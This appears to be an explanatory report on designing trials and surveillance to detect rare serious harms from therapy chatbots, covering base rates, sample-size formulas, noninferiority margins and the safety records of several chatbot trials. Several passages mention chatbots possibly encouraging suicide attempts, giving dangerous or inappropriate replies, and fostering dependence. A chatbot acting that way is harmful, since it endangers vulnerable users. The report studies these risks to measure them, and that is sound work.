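# Trial and surveillance designs that can detect rare serious harms from therapy chatbots

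## Therapy chatbots, serious harms and why cause is hard to establish

A therapy chatbot is software that delivers psychological treatment or support by conversation. The user types or speaks, usually on a phone, and the program responds with questions, advice and exercises, many taken from cognitive behavioral therapy, a talking treatment that works on habits of thought and behavior. Most trials of these programs have enrolled a few hundred people for a few weeks and measured whether symptoms of depression or anxiety fell. A trial of that size can show an average improvement, but it reveals very little about whether the software occasionally makes someone far worse, for example by contributing to a suicide attempt or a psychotic episode. Detecting such harms takes other kinds of study, partly because of what these programs are, which events count as harm and how often those events happen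 anyway.

### Scripted, generative and general-purpose chatbots

The idea of a therapy chatbot is decades old. Joseph Weizenbaum's program ELIZA picked key words out of a user's text and turned them into open-ended questions, and people occasionally used it for emotional support. Diel, Torous and colleagues (2026) note in *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* that Weizenbaum argued against treating mental disorders this way.

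In a scripted chatbot, people write every reply in advance, and the user's entries determine which branch of a fixed decision tree the program follows. Golden and Aboujaoude (2026), in *Toward a Living Meta-Framework for Evaluating Generative AI in Mental Health*, give Woebot, Wysa and Tess as examples. The Woebot app, which many regard as the first therapy chatbot, launched in 2017 and closed in 2025. Such programs often failed to handle long or emotional messages, but they had a safety advantage because a clinician could read every possible reply before any patient saw it.

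A generative chatbot composes each reply using a large language model, a system that has learned from huge amounts of text to produce more of it. The reply is based on the user's words, the conversation so far and the developer's instructions. These replies fit the user better than prewritten ones, but nobody can read them all beforehand. Therabot, which Dartmouth College tested in a randomized trial, works this way. Some products combine the two approaches. Wysa, for example, now runs generative AI inside a rule-bound framework.

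General assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are not therapy chatbots, but people still talk to them about their troubles. *The Parallel Consultation* (Kahlon, Wallace and colleagues, 2026) reports a nationally representative survey from November 2025 in which 19.2% of Americans aged 12 to 21 had asked an AI chatbot for mental health advice. Of those, 63% had told nobody about it. OpenAI estimates that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's roughly 800 million weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. That is about 1.2 million people a week.

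US regulation classifies mental health software by its intended use. Software whose maker intends it to treat a psychiatric condition is a medical device, whereas most mental health apps on sale are consumer wellness products that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has not reviewed, according to the FDA's *Generative Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Digital Mental Health Medical Devices* (2025). Diel and colleagues point out that reviews of chatbots as treatments mostly cover supervised products under research conditions, while much of the severe harm in the literature comes from people using general assistants on their own. A therapy chatbot trial that finds no serious harms therefore offers limited reassurance about ChatGPT, and a death after months of talking to ChatGPT is weak evidence about a supervised therapy program.

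### Which events count as harm

Trials of medical devices take their terms from the international standard ISO 14155, *Clinical investigation of medical devices for human subjects* (2026). It defines an adverse event as any untoward medical occurrence, unintended disease or injury, or untoward clinical sign in a participant, whether or not it is related to the device. This definition is useful because investigators can record events before anyone has decided what caused them. Adverse events that are related to the device are called adverse device effects. These include harm from malfunctions, poor instructions and intentional misuse, so the term would cover harm to a user who had used prompts to bypass a chatbot's safeguards.

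An adverse event is serious if it leads to any of these outcomes, which the Institute for Standardization of Serbia's *serious adverse event* entry lists in the wording of the standard's 2020 edition:

- death;
- a serious deterioration in health, meaning a life-threatening illness or injury, a permanent impairment of the body (chronic disease included), a new or longer hospital stay, or medical or surgical intervention to prevent a life-threatening or permanent condition;
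- foetal distress, foetal death or a birth defect.

A planned hospital stay for an existing condition does not count. ISO's list of the main changes in the 2026 edition includes no change to this definition.

The chatbot harms that worry researchers are suicide and suicide attempts, self-harm without intent to die, psychosis or mania, psychiatric admission, marked worsening of symptoms, and harmful dependence on the chatbot. Some of these do not always meet the standard for seriousness. Suicide is always serious. A suicide attempt is serious if it threatens life or puts the person in hospital, but an attempt that someone survives at home and keeps secret may meet none of the criteria, and investigators may never hear of it. Self-harm without intent to die is much more common than suicide or suicide attempts. In the 2025 survey by SAMHSA (2026), the US federal agency for mental health and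 substance use, 11.2% of Americans aged 12 to 17 reported it in the past year.

Psychosis is a loss of contact with reality, often with delusions, and mania is a period of abnormally high mood and energy. Some clinicians now use the term "AI psychosis" when delusions appear or worsen during heavy chatbot use. Kahlon and colleagues treat the term as a description of case reports rather than an established diagnosis. Research is limited. Of the 119 articles that Diel and colleagues reviewed, seven dealt mainly with psychosis and 36 with dependence.

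Psychiatric admissions are easier to count because hospitals record them, but they are harder to interpret. A chatbot can cause an admission, and perhaps save a life, by persuading a person in danger to go to an emergency department. Marked worsening and dependence are harder to count because both can do real damage without a hospital stay, so a trial that records only serious adverse events will tend to miss them. Researchers are still developing measures of dependence, which appears as emotional reliance on the chatbot and distress without it.

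### Base rates and excess risk

Some people with depression attempt suicide whether or not they use a chatbot. The base rate is how often they do so without one, and the excess risk is whatever the chatbot adds. Among 10,000 people with depression who start using a chatbot, for example, 50 might have attempted suicide within three months without it. If the chatbot raises the risk by a fifth, there will be 60 attempts. All 60 people used the chatbot, and several may have been talking to it the night before, but investigators will rarely be able to tell from their histories which ten attempts were extra. A transcript in which the chatbot encouraged the attempt would be strong evidence against the chatbot, but even that person might have made the attempt anyway. To know that there were ten extra attempts at all, investigators need to know how many would have happened in a similar group without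 the chatbot.

In 2024, 14.4 of every 100,000 Americans died by suicide, according to the American Association of Suicidology's *U.S.A. Suicide* (2026). Among a million app users who resembled the general population, about 144 would die by suicide each year even if the app had no effect. Reports of deaths among users of a popular app are therefore bound to appear, whether or not the app is dangerous.

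Actual base rates depend on who is in the group and on ascertainment, which is how a study finds out that an event has happened. SAMHSA's figures come from a survey that asked more than 60,000 people about the past 12 months. SAMHSA's *2025 Companion Infographic Report* (2026) explains that the survey leaves out residents of mental health institutions and homeless people outside shelters. The figures are therefore probably somewhat low.

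For people in care, researchers mostly work from health records:

- *Complex modeling with detailed temporal predictors* covers the 90 days after some 15 million mental health visits and 10.6 million general medical visits. Depression was the most relevant diagnosis, present in 73% of the first sample and 57% of the second.
- *Suicide‐specific mortality among patients with treatment‐resistant major depressive disorder* compares three groups of patients with depression.
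- *Outcomes associated with antidepressant treatment according to the number of prescriptions* follows a nationwide cohort for an average of four and a half years after a first antidepressant prescription.
- *Premature Death, Suicide, and Nonlethal Intentional Self-Harm After Psychiatric Discharge* gives a count for a whole region, Catalonia, where 49,527 people had a psychiatric hospital stay between 2014 and 2018.

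In the table, a person-year is one person followed for one year. The Catalan rate assumes a population of about 7.5 million.

| Event | Group | Rate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suicide | US population, 2024 | 0.14 per 1,000 people a year | American Association of Suicidology |
| Suicide | Depression alone | 0.4 per 1,000 person-years | *Suicide‐specific mortality among patients with treatment‐resistant major depressive disorder* |
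| Suicide | Depression that has resisted treatment | 1.4 per 1,000 person-years | same |
| Suicide | Depression with earlier suicidal thoughts or attempts | 2.7 per 1,000 person-years | same |
| Suicide attempt | US adults, 2025 | 9 per 1,000 people a year | SAMHSA |
| Suicide attempt | US adolescents aged 12 to 17, 2025 | 29 per 1,000 people a year | same |
| Suicide attempt | Patients after a mental health visit | 6.5 per 1,000 visits, within 90 days | *Complex modeling with detailed temporal predictors* |
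| Suicide attempt | Patients after a general medical visit | 3.3 per 1,000 visits, within 90 days | same |
| Hospital stay for a suicide attempt | People prescribed antidepressants | 2.5 per 1,000 person-years | *Outcomes associated with antidepressant treatment according to the number of prescriptions* |
| Psychiatric admission | Population of Catalonia, 2014–2018 | about 1.3 per 1,000 people a year | *Premature Death, Suicide, and Nonlethal Intentional Self-Harm After Psychiatric Discharge* |
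| Psychiatric admission | People prescribed antidepressants | 13.5 per 1,000 person-years | *Outcomes associated with antidepressant treatment according to the number of prescriptions* |

The 90-day rates count visits, so a patient who comes every week enters the sample many times. The suicide rates for depressed patients include deaths coded as accidental poisoning, which raises them. Doctors also prescribe antidepressants for conditions other than depression, so that cohort only approximates depressed outpatients. The Catalan figure counts each patient once in five years, so it understates how many people enter hospital in a given year. Virginia's hospitals had about 63,600 behavioral health admissions in 2024, the Augusta Free Press reported, which is roughly 7 per 1,000 residents. That figure counts stays, and one person may have several.

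Even so, the differences between groups are too large to be explained by how cases were counted. Suicide is about seven times as common among patients with earlier suicidal thoughts or attempts as among those with depression alone. A trial that excludes people with a suicidal history therefore removes most of the risk it might have observed, and its low event rate will not apply to the public.

How events are detected can matter just as much. US adults report suicide attempts at more than three times the rate at which people on antidepressants enter hospital for one. The survey includes attempts that never reach a hospital, so the gap isn't evidence that the treated patients are safer than the average adult. The care setting also matters. *Predicting suicide attempt or suicide death* reports that 3.45% of visits in Swedish psychiatric care preceded one of these outcomes within 90 days, about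 five times the rate after mental health visits in the table. The Swedish patients were 27 years old on average, and about a tenth of the visits were inpatient. Comparing a chatbot's event count with a published base rate could therefore make the product look dangerous or protective, depending on the rate chosen.

### How a trial supplies the comparison

A randomized trial avoids this problem by creating its own comparison group. Investigators assign the chatbot at random, so the groups differ at the start only by chance, even in characteristics nobody measured. People who aren't assigned the chatbot form the control group, and may receive another treatment, ordinary care, a sham program or nothing for the time being. Investigators then look for events in both groups in the same way. In the example above, they would find about 60 attempts in one group and 50 in the other, although a gap that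 small could easily arise by chance.

How to interpret a trial's results depends on what the control group uses. In many chatbot trials, the control group is a waiting list, whose members get the program later. While they wait, they can use a general AI assistant, and the trial then compares one chatbot with another. If both carry the same risk, the comparison will not show it.

Blinding means keeping some people in a trial unaware of who received what. Participants usually know whether they have a chatbot, but the clinician who judges whether an overdose was a suicide attempt doesn't have to know. Follow-up is the period during which investigators track what happens to participants. It has to cover people who stop using the chatbot, since they may stop because they are getting worse.

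### What makes chatbots harder to study

Rare harms from chatbots are difficult to detect even in a well-run trial, partly because the model can change during the trial. A generative therapy chatbot may rest on a foundation model, a general-purpose model that can serve many products, and the FDA notes that developers intend such models to change rapidly. If a chatbot goes through four versions of equal length in a year-long trial, each version gets only a quarter of the observation time. If one version was dangerous, averaging the results over the whole year can hide the harm it caused. Researchers also can't assume that a safety update removes the risk. Diel and colleagues report that early independent analyses still suggested risks after OpenAI added safeguards to ChatGPT in October 2025.

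Users also choose how much they use a chatbot. Participants in the Therabot trial sent an average of 260 messages over 24 days, but nobody prescribed that number, and an average can hide a few people who talk to the program for hours every night. Suppose that 5% of users do so, and that this triples their risk of a suicide attempt. If their risk would otherwise be the same as everyone else's, the rate across all users rises by only 10%, which is much harder to detect than a tripling. Advisers to the FDA concluded in November 2025 that the relationship between engagement, symptoms and outcomes may not be well understood (FDA, *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee*, 2025).

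People often turn to a chatbot because they are getting worse, so comparing heavy users with light ones can't establish that the chatbot caused harm. In the survey of young Americans, those who had asked a chatbot for mental health advice had nearly twice the odds of having discussed their mental health with a physician in the previous six months. In another survey, of 20,847 US adults, which Kahlon and colleagues describe, more frequent AI use was associated with a roughly 30% higher risk of moderate depression. Neither survey can show whether the AI use or the mental health problems came first. Similarly, hours of conversation before a suicide attempt might mean that the chatbot worsened the crisis, that the crisis led the person to use the chatbot, or both. Randomization protects against this problem only if investigators compare everyone assigned to the chatbot with everyone assigned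 to the control group, regardless of how much each person used it. If they sort participants by how many messages they sent, the heavy-use group will again contain more of the people who were already in trouble.

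## How many participants a study needs to detect a rare harm

The number of participants a study needs depends mainly on how often the event happens without the chatbot and how much the chatbot adds to that rate. The calculation is simplest when no participant has the event.

### What zero events can rule out

Suppose a chatbot causes a serious event in a fraction p of its users. Each user has a 1 − p chance of avoiding it, so the chance that all n users in a study avoid it is (1 − p)^n. If the risk is 1 in 1,000, a study of 300 users has a 0.999^300, or 74%, chance of finding no cases.

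The same expression shows how large the risk could still be after a study finds nothing. Set the chance of zero events to 5% and solve for p:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

p ≈ 3/n

Here ln is the natural logarithm, and the last step works because ln(1 − p) is very close to −p when p is small. If the true risk were higher than 3/n, a study of n users would have zero events less than one time in 20. Statisticians therefore call 3/n the 95% upper limit on the rate, and call the shortcut the rule of three. With zero events, the upper limit is 3% for 100 users, 1% for 300, and 0.1% for 3,000.

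James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand explained the rule to doctors in a 1983 paper, *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?*, although *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* traces it in the medical literature to 1975. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) applied it to published series of keyhole operations on the appendix and gallbladder. None of the series reported an injury to a major blood vessel that led to death or the loss of a limb, but the upper limit on the risk still ranged from 0.4% to 12%, depending on the series.

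The number of users a study needs comes from putting the risk into the equation and solving for n. A study needs 2,995 users, or about 3,000, to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one event that affects 1 user in 1,000. Most chatbot trials are around a tenth of that size, counting both groups.

Drug regulators accept similar limits. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) and its US and Japanese counterparts share a standard for drugs intended for long-term use in non-life-threatening conditions. EMA's *Population Exposure* (1995) puts the usual total at about 1,500 people treated before approval, including 100 treated for at least a year. If none of those 100 has a serious reaction, that is considered reasonable assurance that the one-year rate is no more than 3%, the figure given by the rule of three. Under the same guideline, drug development isn't expected to characterize harms that affect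 fewer than 1 patient in 1,000.

An upper limit can be much higher than the true risk, so it should not be used as an estimate of that risk. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* discusses an example from Hanley and Lippman-Hand in which none of 167 patients had a serious reaction to a new contrast agent, a substance injected to make tissues visible on a scan. The upper limit was 1.8%, about 12 times the known risk of 1.5 per 1,000, but this did not show that the new agent was 12 times as dangerous. The paper argues that using the upper limit in later decisions out of caution can make those decisions worse, and that it is better to combine the data explicitly with existing knowledge. For a chatbot, that knowledge would include the rate of the same event in similar patients.

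The rule also assumes that investigators find every event. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers who see a claim of "no serious adverse effects" to ask how thoroughly the investigators looked, in how many people and for how long. If a trial's methods detect only half of all suicide attempts, zero recorded attempts among 300 users gives an upper limit of 2% instead of 1%. Each subgroup also has its own limit. If 300 of 3,000 users are adolescents and none of them has an event, the upper limit for adolescents is 1%, even if the limit for all users is lower.

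### Why most of these harms need a control group

The rule of three works best for events that almost never happen on their own. FDA's *Premarketing Risk Assessment* (2005) gives severe liver injury and aplastic anemia, a failure of the bone marrow, as examples. Their expected rate in a trial is close to zero, so even a few well-documented cases with no other likely explanation are a warning, with or without a control group. But when the event could be part of the illness being treated, such as an asthma attack in someone taking an asthma drug, investigators need a control group.

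Suicide attempts among people with depression are like the asthma attacks, because some would happen anyway. In the previous section's example, 0.5% of people with depression attempted suicide within three months without a chatbot. If 300 such people use a harmless chatbot, there is a 22% chance of zero attempts. If the chatbot doubles the risk to 1%, the chance is still 5%. Zero attempts would therefore only just rule out a doubling, and we could learn almost nothing from one or two. *Real world safety of methoxyflurane analgesia in the emergency setting*, a study of an inhaled painkiller, had the same problem at a larger scale. Zero liver events among its 1,250 patients would have put the upper limit on the rate at 2.4 per 1,000, but about 16 such events were expected in that population anyway, so the study added a comparison group.

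With two groups, investigators compare the proportion who have the event in the control group, p₀, with the proportion in the chatbot group, p₁. Chance alone will make the two differ somewhat. With n people in each group, the standard error of the difference, which measures how far it typically strays from its true value, is:

√{[p₀(1 − p₀) + p₁(1 − p₁)] / n}

By convention, investigators call a difference statistically significant if it is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. A harmless chatbot would produce a difference that large, in one direction or the other, in 5% of trials. The 5% is the two-sided significance level. Power is the chance that the trial detects a harm of a given size if the harm is real. A true difference of exactly 1.96 standard errors would give a power of only 50%, since half of all trials would land below the threshold by chance. To raise power to 80%, the true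 difference has to be another 0.84 standard errors larger, or 2.80 in all. *Recommended methodologies for clinical investigations of high-risk medical devices* recommends at least 80% power at this significance level for European device trials. Setting the true difference to 2.80 standard errors and solving for n gives the sample size:

n per group = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₀(1 − p₀) + p₁(1 − p₁)] / (p₁ − p₀)²

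If a chatbot doubles a risk from 0.5% to 1%, the term in square brackets is 0.004975 + 0.0099 = 0.014875, and the squared difference is 0.005² = 0.000025. Dividing the first by the second gives 595, and multiplying by 2.80², or about 7.85, gives roughly 4,700 people in each group. Detecting a doubling of a 0.1% risk takes about 23,500 per group. Detecting a rise in suicides from 15 deaths per 100,000 people a year (close to the US rate) to 30 takes about 157,000 people per group, followed for a full year.

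Smaller increases are much harder to detect because halving the difference between groups roughly quadruples the number of participants needed. The previous section's example had 50 attempts among 10,000 people without the chatbot and 60 among 10,000 with it. A trial of that size would have a power of only about 16%, and reaching 80% would take about 86,000 people per group.

### Why the number of events matters most

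The three trials that can detect a doubling would each record about 70 events, even though they have 4,700, 23,500 and 157,000 people per group. In the smallest, investigators would expect about 23 events in the control group and 47 in the chatbot group.

A study's ability to detect a rare harm depends mainly on how many events it records. If the groups are equal in size and the chatbot is harmless, each event is equally likely to occur in either group. If the chatbot doubles the risk, about two events in three will occur in the chatbot group. Telling these two possibilities apart takes about the same number of events however rare the harm is, but a rarer harm requires more participants to produce that many events.

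The formula for the number of events uses the hazard ratio (HR), the event rate in the chatbot group divided by the rate in the control group over the follow-up period. Investigators work with its logarithm, which puts a doubling and a halving at the same distance from no effect. Oncostat's *Sample Size computation methods for survival endpoints* gives the derivation, which David Schoenfeld published in 1983. With equal groups, the variance of the estimated ln HR is about 4/e, where e is the total number of events in both groups. The standard error is the square root of that, and ln HR again has to be 2.80 standard errors from zero. Solving for e gives:

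e = 4 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / (ln HR)²

The result is about 65 events for a hazard ratio of 2, 191 for 1.5 and 456 for 1.3. The formula doesn't include the base rate. Investigators need it only to convert events into participants, which they do by dividing the required number of events by the average chance that a participant has one. The table gives the sample sizes from the two-group formula, with the required events in the last row.

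| Rate without the chatbot | People per group, risk doubled | People per group, risk up by half | People per group, risk up by 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 4,700 | 15,600 | 39,900 |
| 0.1% | 23,500 | 78,400 | 200,000 |
| 15 per 100,000 | 157,000 | 523,000 | 1.34 million |
| Events needed in both groups together | 65 | 191 | 456 |

The figure of 65 events is slightly too low. Schoenfeld's formula requires the two groups to have nearly equal risks, as *From Test Performance to Risk-Based Effect Sizes* (2026) shows, but here one risk is double the other. If two thirds of the events fall in the chatbot group, the variance is 4.5/e and the trial needs about 74 events. According to *Sample size and power calculations for causal inference with time-to-event outcomes* (2026), the formula gives too low a number in trials with equal groups, though the error is small for hazard ratios near 1. All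 of these numbers assume a single analysis at the end, and repeated analyses can raise them somewhat.

Investigators can also fix the number of events in advance and run the trial until that many have occurred. If they overestimated the base rate, the trial takes longer but keeps its planned statistical power.

### Enrolling people at higher risk

Choosing participants who are more likely to have the event is called enrichment. Each year, 2.7 per 1,000 people with depression and earlier suicidal thoughts or attempts die by suicide (see the table in the previous section). To detect a doubling of the suicide rate, a study needs to follow about 8,700 such people per group for a year, compared with 157,000 from the general population.

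A questionnaire can narrow the group further. The ninth item of the PHQ-9, a standard depression questionnaire, covers thoughts of death or self-harm. In *Risk for Suicide Attempts Assessed Using the Patient Health Questionnaire–9*, 4.8% of the adolescents who answered "nearly every day" went on to attempt suicide. If a trial's control group attempted suicide at that rate, about 450 people per group would be enough to detect a doubling. But a trial limited to these adolescents would leave out most of those who go on to attempt suicide. Of the adolescents who attempted suicide within a year, 67.9% had reported no thoughts of death or self-harm on that item.

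Enrichment also assumes that the chatbot multiplies whatever risk a person already has, which may be wrong. A chatbot might instead add about the same risk for everyone, for example by occasionally giving dangerous advice. Suppose it causes one extra event per 1,000 users. If the base rate is 0.1%, this doubles the rate, and a trial can detect it with 23,500 people per group. If the base rate is 1%, the rate rises only from ten events per 1,000 to eleven, and the trial needs about 163,000 people per group. For this kind of harm, a trial therefore needs fewer participants if it recruits people at low risk.

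High-risk people are still worth including because they will use the product. For diabetes drugs, the FDA's *Diabetes Mellitus* (2008) recommended enrolling older patients and those with advanced disease or kidney damage, because trials would then record more heart attacks and strokes and because these patients were likely to take the drug after approval.

### Following people for longer

If the event rate and the hazard ratio stay constant, following everyone for two years instead of one roughly halves the number of participants needed. If participants join evenly throughout a one-year trial, their average follow-up is six months, so the trial needs about twice as many people as one that follows everyone for the full year.

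Longer follow-up can make a trial less able to detect a harm that comes early. Suppose that a chatbot doubles the risk of a suicide attempt for three months, after which most people stop using it and their risk returns to normal. Over a full year, the hazard ratio averages only 1.25. Comparing attempts over the whole year therefore takes three times as many people as comparing only those in the first three months. But a three-month trial would miss a dependence on the chatbot that takes a year to develop. According to the EMA guideline, most drug reactions first appear in the first few months, but some serious ones may appear only after six months.

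Investigators who don't know when a harm will appear can plan separate analyses of early and late events, or use a test that allows the hazard ratio to change over time. Such a test requires more participants. *An approach to trial design and analysis* calculates that one version needs about 20% more events than the standard test if the hazard ratio turns out to be constant.

### Counting several kinds of event together

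A composite outcome counts a participant as having an event if any one of several things happens, such as a suicide attempt or a psychiatric admission. This can greatly raise the event rate. In a heart failure example in *Empirical Comparison of Win Ratio and Joint Frailty Models*, about 54% of patients would die or be hospitalized during follow-up. The trial needed 1,156 events to detect a 15% reduction with 80% power, which required only about 2,100 patients.

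Whether a composite outcome helps to detect a chatbot's harms depends on which events the chatbot affects. Among people prescribed antidepressants, the yearly rates in the previous section were 2.5 per 1,000 for hospital stays after a suicide attempt and 13.5 per 1,000 for psychiatric admissions. For simplicity, we assume that these happen to different people. Detecting a doubling of hospital stays after a suicide attempt takes about 9,400 people per group for a year. If the chatbot doubles both outcomes, detecting the rise in a composite of the two takes only about 1,400 per group. If it doubles only the hospital stays after an attempt, the composite rises from 16 to 18.5 per 1,000, and detecting that takes about 42,600 per group because the psychiatric admissions add mostly noise. If the chatbot also prevents some admissions, or gets people in crisis to a hospital sooner, the composite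 can change in ways that have little to do with safety.

The best composite endpoints therefore combine events that the same mechanism would plausibly cause, and investigators report each part separately. The hazard ratio for the composite may change over time even if the ratio for each part is constant. For this reason, *Design of Trials with Composite Endpoints with the R Package CompAREdesign* describes software that bases the sample size on an average hazard ratio.

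### Unequal groups

A developer may want to assign two participants to the chatbot for each one in the control group, perhaps because people are more willing to join if they will probably get it. If a fraction r of the participants get the chatbot, the 4 in Schoenfeld's formula becomes 1/[r(1 − r)]. A two-to-one split therefore raises the required number of events by an eighth, from 65 to about 74 for a doubled risk.

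A trial looking for harm needs more events when the chatbot group is larger than the control group. *Sample size and power calculations for causal inference with time-to-event outcomes* shows that with unequal groups the formula can overestimate or underestimate the number of events needed. If two thirds of participants get a chatbot that doubles the risk, the control group contributes only a fifth of the events. Its rate is then poorly measured, and the trial needs about 102 events. If two thirds are in the control group instead, the events split evenly and about 65 are enough.

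Very unequal groups make sense when adding people to one group takes almost no effort. *Sodium channel-inhibiting drugs and cancer survival* describes a planned study of existing medical records, with 20 patients who didn't take the drugs for each one who did. This design requires 1,344 deaths to detect a hazard ratio of 1.42, about five times as many as equal groups would need. But only 686 of the roughly 13,700 patients need to have taken the drugs.

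### Dropout and non-use

Investigators can't count events among participants who drop out and can't be traced. If 30% of participants can't be traced from the start, the suicide trial needs about 224,000 people per group instead of 157,000. This assumes the people who leave are no different from those who stay. If people whose condition is worsening leave the chatbot group more often, the trial can miss the harm however many people it enrolls. Linking participants to hospital and death records can prevent much of this loss of data.

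Participants who never open the chatbot also increase the sample size a trial needs, even if they complete every survey, because the chatbot cannot harm them. If half of the chatbot group never uses it, a doubled risk among users becomes a 50% increase across the group. At a base rate of 0.1%, the trial then needs 78,400 people per group instead of 23,500. Excluding non-users from the analysis would break the randomization, so investigators have to allow for them when they choose the sample size.

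The control group's use of general assistants, described in the previous section, has a similar effect. If everyone in the chatbot group uses the chatbot and half of the control group uses an equally risky assistant, the trial compares rates of 0.2% and 0.15% and needs about 110,000 people per group.

### Ruling out a harm above a set margin

A trial that finds no significant difference has not shown that the chatbot is safe. Suppose two of 150 people given a chatbot attempt suicide, compared with one of 150 in the control group. The difference is far from significant, but the 95% confidence interval for the risk ratio, roughly the range of true values that fit the data, runs from about 0.2 to 22. The result is consistent with a chatbot that prevents four in five attempts and with one that increases them about twentyfold.

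Larger trials can also be inconclusive. In the trial of 20,000 people with 60 attempts against 50, the interval for the risk ratio runs from about 0.82 to 1.75. The chatbot might prevent about 10 attempts per 10,000 users or cause about 30. Reporting this as "no significant difference in suicide attempts" would be accurate, but many readers would take it as reassurance.

A noninferiority trial reverses the burden of proof. Before the trial starts, investigators choose a margin, the largest increase in risk they will accept. The chatbot passes only if the upper end of the confidence interval is below that margin. A small trial can't pass just because it recorded few events, since its interval will be too wide. Even the trial of 20,000 people would fail with a margin of 1.5.

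If the chatbot doesn't change the risk, the number of events needed for an 80% chance of passing comes from the same formula, with the margin in place of the hazard ratio. Ruling out a doubling of the risk takes about 65 events, a 50% increase about 191, and a 30% increase about 456. Ruling out a 30% increase takes about 1,125 events if the chatbot actually raises the risk by 10%, but only about 232 if it lowers the risk by 10%.

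The FDA used two such margins for diabetes drugs in its 2008 guidance, after concerns that some of them might cause heart attacks and strokes. Before approval, a company had to show that the upper end of the 95% interval for the risk ratio was below 1.8. If it was still above 1.3, the company generally had to run another trial after approval to bring it below 1.3. By the formula, the 1.8 margin takes about 91 events and the 1.3 margin about 456, so the FDA let patients use a drug on the weaker evidence while the company collected the stronger evidence. The FDA also said that an estimated ratio of 1.5 would not be reassuring, even if the interval stayed below 1.8.

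Trials need many participants mainly because they must observe enough events, so they often choose a common outcome. *A randomized, double-blind, placebo-controlled trial to assess safety and tolerability during treatment*, which tested the diabetes drug Cycloset, counted serious adverse events of every kind. Its designers expected them in 8% of the placebo group, so a sample of 2,991 could provide the 235 affected participants they needed for a margin of 1.5. A chatbot trial could also count all serious adverse events, but a broken leg would then count as much as a suicide attempt, and a large increase in attempts could still fit within the margin.

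The FDA withdrew the diabetes margins in 2020, after none of the completed trials had found an increase in events caused by blocked blood flow to the heart or brain and some had found a reduction. The replacement draft, *Type 2 Diabetes Mellitus* (2020), instead recommends at least 4,000 patient-years of exposure to a new drug, with 1,500 patients treated for at least a year and 500 for at least two. A similar standard would be weak for suicidal behavior. At 2.5 hospital stays for suicide attempts per 1,000 person-years, 4,000 person-years would produce about ten, or 20 with an equally large control group, far short of the 65 needed to exclude a doubling. However, the draft says that if there is a specific concern before approval, a company may have to collect a minimum number of relevant events to exclude a meaningful risk.

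Investigators can also set the margin as an absolute difference, such as no more than 0.5 percentage points. This is easier to explain to patients, but it becomes too lenient if events are rarer than expected. With an expected base rate of 1%, a margin of 0.5 points allows a 50% increase in risk, but if the actual rate is 0.2%, the same margin allows the risk to rise to 0.7%, three and a half times the base rate. *Assessment of Noninferiority Margins in Cardiovascular Medicine Trials* recalculated margins from the trials' actual event rates, and the conclusion changed in one trial out of four. It suggests that setting both an absolute and a relative margin may be safest. This seems sensible for chatbot trials that exclude people with a suicidal history, because they are likely to have fewer events than a published base rate implies.

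## What chatbot trials have recorded and left out

The best-known trials of generative therapy chatbots gave the program to between about 80 and 340 people for two to twelve weeks. By the calculations in the previous section, that is far too few people to detect a doubling of suicide attempts. Investigators designed these trials mostly to measure symptoms, engagement or user satisfaction, and looked for harm as a secondary aim. The value of the safety results depends on whom the investigators excluded, how they looked for adverse events and who decided what had caused those events.

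### How four trials looked for harm

The Therabot trial enrolled 210 adults with major depression, generalized anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder. According to Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits*, 106 got the chatbot and 104 were put on a waiting list as the control group. The app prompted its users every day for four weeks, and they could keep using it without prompts for another four. Symptoms improved more in the Therabot group than on the waiting list. *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* (Heinz, Mackin and Trudeau, 2025) also reports that staff had to step in 15 times over safety concerns, which included expressions of suicidal thoughts, and 13 times to correct an inappropriate reply, such as one that gave medical advice.

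The trial excluded people in treatment for active suicidality, bipolar disorder or active psychosis, according to a copy of its August 2023 registration, trials.co's *Chatbot for Depression, Anxiety, and Eating Disorders* (2023). Olisaeloka, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Mechanisms and Risk Mitigation in Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots*, report that it also excluded people with severe depression and that clinicians supervised all of Therabot's replies. The registration lists only symptom questionnaires as outcomes. It also states that the trial had no data monitoring committee, also called a data and safety monitoring board (DSMB), an independent group that reviews a trial's data as they come in and can recommend stopping it.

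The 15 safety interventions can't show whether Therabot made suicidal crises more or less common, because there is no comparable count for the control group. People on the waiting list had no conversations for staff to read, so just as many of them may have had suicidal thoughts without anyone noticing.

Woebot Health avoided this problem in a 2023 trial by giving everyone a chatbot. Campellone, Flom and colleagues (2025), in *Safety and User Experience of a Generative Artificial Intelligence Digital Mental Health*, randomly assigned 81 adults to a generative version of Woebot and 79 to a scripted version for two weeks, without telling them which they had. They excluded anyone who had suicidal thoughts with a plan or intent, or had attempted suicide in the past year. They looked for adverse events in the conversations and at scheduled assessments, and found none that were serious or related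 to the device. The paper doesn't report who judged whether an event was related, or how many other adverse events each group had. The safety plan included guidelines for stopping after a serious event related to the study, but the paper doesn't mention a data and safety monitoring board.

After the trial, the study team checked all 2,207 generated replies against a few rules, such as not giving medical advice or a diagnosis. Every reply passed, even one that told a hungover user that drinking too much can mean "having a good time and creating memories." But a separate program had screened everything users typed for a clear intent to harm themselves or others, or for recent action of that kind. It withheld flagged messages from the language model and offered the user a list of helplines. It flagged at least one message from 20 of the 81 people in the generative group, and from 13 of 78 in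 the scripted group. This safeguard is sensible, but it means that the perfect score is very weak evidence of how the model would answer a suicidal user.

Limbic Care is an app that combines a chatbot with exercises from cognitive behavioral therapy. *Increasing engagement with cognitive-behavioral therapy (CBT) using generative AI* (McFadyen, Habicht and colleagues, 2026) compared it with a digital workbook that covered the same material. The researchers recruited 540 US adults through Prolific, a website where people take part in research for pay. For six weeks, 322 had the app and 218 had the workbook. The researchers later removed nine people from the workbook group because they had been exposed to both. The trial excluded people who said they were at risk of harming themselves or others. It also excluded people who were already in therapy, had recently changed their psychiatric medication,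 drank at least ten units of alcohol a week or used recreational drugs more than weekly.

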